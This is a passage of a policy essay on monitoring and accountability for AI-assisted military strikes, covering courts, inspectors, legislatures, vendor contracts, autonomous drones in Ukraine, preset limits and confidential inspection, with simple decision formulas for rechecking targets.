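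Dutch courts have been willing to examine targeting decisions. In 2022 a court in The Hague held the state liable for bombing a walled compound in the Afghan district of Chora in 2007, because the government had not shown that it had enough information to treat the compound as a military target. The ruling gives a military a reason to keep good records, because the state may lose a case without them.

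Israel's system can produce a finding during a war, but the military controls it. The Dutch system is more independent but may take ten years to produce one. A standing civilian body with access to strike logs could be both quick and independent.

### Commanders and inspectors

Commanders are the only enforcers who can stop a strike in the next few minutes. The law of war also requires them to prevent breaches by their subordinates, and to report and punish any that occur. But they may be judging their own decisions, and punishment is often mild. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. The early 2025 poll shows that senior commanders may value civilian protection more than their political superiors do, but that those superiors can overrule them. Hegseth's Pentagon, as The Intercept notes, had already fired the military's top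 lawyers, who might have objected.

Inspectors general can obtain documents that outsiders never see and publish what they find. In their 2026 evaluation, the inspectors found that the steering committee had stopped meeting and the data platform had lost its funding. But officials refused to let them watch a committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress. The inspectors finished their work in September 2025 and published it in May 2026, more than two months after Minab. They can only recommend action, and both recommendations remained unresolved. A former head of harm assessments at the Center told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" because it played down the damage.

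The DoD Inspector General's office has since begun evaluating Southern Command's targeting cycle, according to its project notice. Such an inspection could find faulty procedures before another strike if the results come out quickly.

### Legislatures and courts

A legislature can withhold money, write duties into law and question officials in public. Public questioning seems to have some effect. Cooper told the Senate that Central Command had not examined the reported strikes on schools and hospitals. Five days later he told the House that he and his team had spent the weekend examining them, and had matched only the Minab school to an American strike, though a weekend is a very short time to assess nearly 40 reports properly.

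Reporting duties can also force disclosures. In August 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged in an annual count required by Congress that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the count excluded deaths in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. A military can therefore comply with a reporting law and still give Congress an incomplete count by choosing which deaths to include.

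Letters from lawmakers are much weaker. Ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth about the programme in July, ProPublica reported, and 25 senators had demanded the Minab findings. Members of a minority party generally cannot issue subpoenas or pass a budget on their own. Congress could make part of the Pentagon's budget depend on a functioning civilian-harm office, but only if a majority supported it.

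Victims of an American strike abroad have little prospect of reaching a court that could punish or compensate. American courts rarely examine such strikes. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that the United States had destroyed in 1998 after linking it to chemical weapons. The judges held that the decision to attack was a political question. The civilian-harm laws of 2018 and 2022 do not expressly let survivors sue. The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over Minab unless Iran accepts it or the UN Security Council refers the case, and the United States can veto a referral.

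### What a supplier can secure

Anthropic's contract terms barred two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse to sell its product for a particular use and draw public attention to it. But Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from turning to other companies, and its two conditions did not cover most of the AI work in Iran. People formally approved the targets that Claude helped staff to process, so this was decision support rather than a fully autonomous weapon. The school in Minab would still have been on the target list even if the Pentagon had fully complied with Anthropic's restrictions.

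Contract terms that give monitors evidence would help them more than terms that ban a few uses. A contract could require the supplier to preserve every model version used in a strike, hand over its logs and report known faults within a day. It could also give the military's inspectors the right to test the system without the supplier's help. Suppliers may be unable to see how staff use a model on a classified network, so the military cannot rely on them to do the monitoring.

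If only one company insists on such terms, it may lose the contract to a competitor that doesn't. Congress could prevent this by requiring the terms in every purchase of targeting software. The Pentagon would then have to enforce them, because survivors of a strike have no rights under a contract between a military and its vendor.

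## What combat makes hard or impossible to monitor

Even a military with strict laws and enough inspectors cannot call off a drone once its radio link has failed. Urgency, enemy deception and secrecy also limit what monitors can do. Better procedures can reduce these problems but not eliminate them.

### Drones that lose contact

A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by radio, using video from the drone. In Ukraine, the drone often loses this link shortly before impact because both armies jam radio signals near the front. Terminal guidance lets it finish the attack without the link. According to the Kyiv Independent, the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video still works, and the drone keeps heading for it after the connection fails. The software stores an image of the object and searches for it in each new frame. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that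 this lets the drone follow a moving target.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. This may also benefit civilians, because fewer drones miss and explode in unintended places. At a 15% success rate, almost six drones miss for every one that hits, compared with one miss for every three hits at 75%. But CSIS adds that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius".

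The software could once recognise a target from 300 metres away, and can now do so from about 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers these distances in 11, 36 and 72 seconds. If the link fails as soon as the drone locks on, nobody can stop it during that time, even if a child runs into the road.

Long-range drones can be out of contact for much longer. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains that they navigate by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, and that software recognises military equipment on the final approach.

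If an army required drones to abandon an attack whenever they lost contact, the enemy could stop every attack by jamming. A narrower, more realistic rule would let a drone continue if its pilot had already selected a military target in an area without known civilians, but require it to break off over inhabited streets.

Terminal guidance of this kind leaves the choice of target to a person, but newer drones can make that choice too. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the Bumblebee drone, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can pick out a target from a stored database and attack it with or without a pilot. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

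### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to the petrol station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the final target. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system killing civilians.

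No operator could have intervened during the final approach. The drone had no antenna for communicating with a pilot, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was sending radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

Investigators therefore had to work from wreckage. In several drones they found a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It held unencrypted terrain images and code that showed which objects the software had learned to attack. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the data came from drones that had not exploded. Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. There is good evidence that Russia is testing such drones, but it is less certain that this one chose its own target, since that conclusion depends on Ukrainian officials' accounts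 and partly on the drone's similarity to others.

Even if the software chose the target, that choice may not have caused the deaths. A person had picked a petrol station in a city, and the drone then hit something else. Investigators who looked only for a recognition error would miss both facts.

Outsiders would have learned much less if Russia had encrypted the data. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their own onboard software so that Russia cannot copy it. Encryption is sensible in a war, but it means that only the military that launched the drone can readily explain what it did.

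That military should therefore save a record before launch. The record should include a copy of the model, the map, the permitted target types and what staff knew about civilians nearby. Investigators could later run the saved model on images of the area to see which targets it would have selected. They would still lack footage of the last seconds unless the drone had managed to transmit it or another drone was filming. Transmitting can also reveal a drone's position to the enemy.

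Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in attacks on Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks, but deaths there could easily go unreported.

### Limits set before launch

If nobody can supervise a weapon in flight, commanders have to restrict it beforehand. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself. The draft says states "must", rather than "should", have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations. But according to a UN transcript, when the group finished its work in September 2026, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements created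 no new legal obligations.

A smaller search area can make a weapon considerably safer. Suppose a drone looks for military lorries in a district with ten civilian lorries per square kilometre, and its software mistakes 2% of civilian lorries for military ones. The chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.98^(10 × area in km²)

The chance is about 55% if the drone searches 4 square kilometres and about 10% if it searches half a square kilometre. Searching for longer also adds risk, because more lorries drive through. The formula treats each lorry as a separate chance of error, so the risk could be far higher if the model misidentifies a type of lorry that is common in the district.

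Restricting the types of target can help even more. The ICRC (2026) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as military tanks. This would rule out attacks by these weapons on propane tanks at a petrol station or on a house that fighters have occupied. The house is a military objective only because of how the fighters are using it, and a weapon's camera may not show that use.

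Limits set before launch cannot cover everything that happens afterward. If a bus stops beside a tank five minutes into a permitted 20-minute search, the weapon is still within its limits. Designers can add a self-abort function that breaks off the attack when the software loses sight of the target, its confidence in the identification drops, or it detects people nearby. But if the software mistakes the bus for a troop carrier, its confidence may not drop and the attack may continue.

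A drone that breaks off an attack still carries explosives. It needs to disarm them or reach open ground, and it may not have enough battery to get there. The people in Zaporizhzhia died when a drone failed to reach its target, so an abandoned attack can also kill. Preset limits can be a reasonable substitute for supervision at sea or along an evacuated front line, but a poor one in a town.

### When another check is worth the delay

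For many strikes, staff could check the target again but would lose time by doing so. A further check is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the target is civilian, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal this, and *H* is the number of civilians the strike would otherwise kill. Their product is the expected number of civilian deaths the check would prevent. *L* is the expected loss from waiting, also in lives.

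The table uses invented numbers to compare a suspected depot with a launcher that seems about to fire. Analysts would check the depot against a new satellite image and the launcher by watching one more minute of drone video. Waiting that minute raises the chance of a launch by 20 percentage points, and the missile would kill three people on average.

| | Suspected depot | Launcher about to fire |
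|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is civilian (*p*) | 2% | 5% |
| Chance that the check reveals this (*d*) | 90% | 30% |
| Civilians the strike would kill (*H*) | 50 | 4 |
| Deaths the check should prevent | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Expected loss from waiting (*L*) | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Result | Check again | Do not wait |

Staff don't need accurate numbers for the depot, because they should still check even if *p* were 50 times smaller. For the launcher, the extra minute would be worthwhile only if *p* exceeded 50%. But an attack on a vehicle that is as likely to be civilian as military would be very hard to defend. The rule only helps staff decide whether to check again, and it cannot make a strike lawful.

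The loss from waiting, *L*, can change quickly. Once the launcher has fired and is driving away, *L* is only the harm it might do if it escapes and fires again later. Another minute of video may then be worthwhile, particularly if the road leads into a town.

The rule can also show when to stop checking. If a check finds nothing wrong, the chance that the target is civilian falls to

new *p* = *p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *d*)

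For the depot, it falls from 2% to about 0.2%. A second check of the same quality should prevent 0.09 deaths, more than the 0.01 lost by waiting. A third should prevent only 0.009, so staff can stop after two. This holds only if each check uses new evidence.

Commanders could abuse the rule by exaggerating the loss from waiting. Before the Minab strike, they reportedly bypassed warnings for "expediency", although attacking one building a day later would have lost them almost nothing. The log should record the estimated loss and the reason for it. Monitors can then compare the estimates with what happened to the targets that staff did delay. If commanders predicted that 20% of those targets would escape or fire, and only 2% did, their estimates were too high.

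Better records would not settle how to weigh different people's lives. *L* can include the attacker's own soldiers, and people have long disagreed about how much risk soldiers should accept to spare foreign civilians. The formula counts every life equally, but commanders who give more weight to their own troops will wait less often.

### Enemies who know the safeguards

An enemy who learns which signs the software relies on will try to hide them. CSIS reports that AI can recognize some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that developers must keep retraining their models on new battlefield data as the enemy improves its methods. A model's results from last month may therefore overstate how well it works now.

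Deception can put civilians at risk even when the attacker tries to avoid harming them. If an enemy places an inflatable launcher beside a block of flats, a strike on the decoy may kill the residents. An enemy may also move real missiles in ordinary lorries. If one in 200 lorries of a given type carries missiles, an attacker who strikes them on appearance alone will be wrong 199 times out of 200. Retraining a model on pictures of captured missile lorries could cause this error, so developers should also test each new version on civilian lorries of the same type.

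Fighters sometimes use schools, hospitals or homes as cover. The law of war forbids them to use civilians as shields, but if they do, the attacker still has its own duties towards those civilians. A school that troops turn into a barracks can become a lawful target. A hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian role. Even then, the attacker must normally give a warning and allow time for the misuse to stop.

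It can be hard to tell whether civilians near a military site are being used as shields or just happen to be there. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Minab school stood fewer than 100 yards from the naval base. A ban on every strike within 100 metres of a school would have protected part of the base, whether or not anyone had intended the school to shield it. Commanders could keep more options than under such a ban by using smaller weapons near the school or attacking at night, when the pupils are at home.

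An enemy who knows what stops an attack can exploit it, for example by painting a red cross on a depot or submitting false reports of civilians to keep real targets on hold. A military can make this harder by keeping search distances and confidence thresholds secret, and by having a person review each hold quickly. Someone outside the unit that wants to strike should count how often such abuse occurs, because attackers have an interest in exaggerating it. If 2 of 200 holds protect a hidden launcher, abolishing the holds would endanger up to 198 other places.

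### Secrecy and confidential inspection

The risk of abuse is a good reason to keep some details of monitoring secret, but militaries often withhold far more than the enemy could use.

| Information | Reason for secrecy | Who could still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence thresholds and search distances | The enemy could exploit them | Inspectors with security clearance |
| Imagery and intercepted messages | They can reveal a source or what a sensor can detect | Inspectors, with the most sensitive details covered |
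| An ally's intelligence | The ally may stop sharing it | The attacking state should at least learn its date and type |
| Training data and test results | They contain trade secrets and show the model's weaknesses | Inspectors, and in part the public |
| Place and time of a strike, and whether staff used AI | Usually weak once the weapon has landed | The public, after a short delay |

Intelligence agencies often forbid allies to pass on what they are told, and may not explain where the information came from. An ally's aircrew may then bomb a building knowing only that a partner has called it a valid target, much as the Dutch did in Hawija. Suppliers also withhold information, so the military may not know what data a company trained its model on, and each side may assume the other has checked for a particular fault.

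Confidential inspection could help with much of this, and it has precedents. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can enter sensitive sites while the host state covers unrelated equipment and logs off its computers. The International Committee of the Red Cross visits prisoners of war and normally reports what it finds only to the authorities holding them.

For AI-assisted strikes, inspectors could pick cases at random from a numbered log and read the files in the military's own secure rooms. They would check the files against the digital fingerprints stored outside the command and publish only totals. If a share *q* of strikes lacked a required check, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* would be

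1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 5% of strikes lacked the check, a sample of 100 files would reveal the problem 99% of the time. If only 1% lacked it, the same sample would reveal the problem 63% of the time, and inspectors would need about 300 files to raise that chance to 95%. Inspectors could also run the military's model on their own test images and leave with only the error rates. They would not need to see how the model works, and the military could not prepare it for the test.

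Random sampling cannot reveal a strike that nobody logged, so inspectors would have to compare the log with satellite images of damage and independent records of deaths. The public would also have to trust inspectors whose evidence it could not see. A country at war is very unlikely to open its targeting files to its enemy, or to inspectors it suspects of helping that enemy.

Küsters and Conradie argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (2026) that human oversight of military AI fails mainly because of incentives and politics, and that the technical problems are often manageable. They think Western limits on military AI are strategically defensible only if other countries make commitments that outsiders can verify. Otherwise, they argue, Western countries would take on the disadvantages of those limits without much benefit to civilians.

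This argument is strong against a rule that would let an enemy defeat every drone by jamming it, but much weaker against checks on fixed targets. Comparing a suspected depot with a recent image takes minutes and can save the people inside as well as an expensive missile, so a military has good reason to do it whatever Russia or China does.

### Deaths that policy allows

Some critics think monitoring addresses the wrong problem, because most civilian deaths come from permissive policy rather than error. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that more accurate targeting AI will not reduce civilian harm, since the harm also stems from military doctrine and strategy. It cites a New York Times investigation which found that Israel had raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept in a Gaza strike from 10 to 20, and allowed harm to more than 100 in some cases.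 It also cites Israeli military data indicating that 83% of the Palestinians killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians.

The 83% figure counts a death as civilian unless the military had listed the person by name as a dead fighter, so it may be too high. It also does not separate mistakes from deaths that commanders had expected and accepted. An error check would not have prevented a strike that killed 20 civilians if the commander had expected that many deaths and approved it. Similarly, better recognition of emblems would not protect a medic whom soldiers attack on purpose.

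The claim that better accuracy won't reduce harm at all goes too far. If policy accounts for a share *s* of the deaths and monitoring prevents a share *m* of the others, total deaths fall by

(1 − *s*) × *m*

If policy causes 80% of civilian deaths and monitoring could prevent half of the rest, monitoring would reduce the total by 10%, or 1,000 deaths in a war that would otherwise kill 10,000 civilians. The 80% is an assumption, because nobody has reliably measured the share, and it must differ between wars. The school at Minab was on the target list by mistake, and no policy on acceptable casualties called for its destruction.

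Policy and error also affect each other. A commander who is allowed to kill up to 20 civilians in a strike has less reason to find out whether there are 5 or 15 in the building. Monitors can record the limit and compare expected deaths with actual deaths, which gives legislators and judges evidence about the policy. Even so, if policy causes most of the deaths in a war, lowering the limit should take priority over improving the software.

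### Monitoring weapons that some want banned

Another objection is that monitoring makes unacceptable systems look respectable. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, quoted by the Arab Reform Initiative, said AI let Israel achieve the results of carpet bombing while keeping "the legitimacy of a data-driven assault". A government with logs, reviewers and inspectors could claim that legitimacy even more convincingly. Many states and campaigners want binding rules on autonomous weapons instead. After the Geneva conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots director Nicole van Rooijen warned that delaying a treaty puts civilians at risk. Her statement, quoted by Løvold, also mentioned AI in the targeting cycle.

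Monitoring can begin before a ban and work alongside one. A binding treaty is years away at best, and armed forces will keep using these systems in the meantime. Enforcing a ban would also require records, because a drone whose pilot chose the target can look the same from the outside as one that chose its own. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to look for antennas and read the code. Without such evidence, a state that broke the ban could claim that an operator had chosen the target.

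The objection is much stronger against monitors who approve everything. Monitors should publish how many strikes they stopped and which systems they suspended, and disclose when they could not examine something. They should also be willing to advise against using a weapon at all. If commanders want to release a drone over a town to hunt for people, with no way to recall it and no record of what it attacks, the only useful thing a monitor can do is recommend against launching it.
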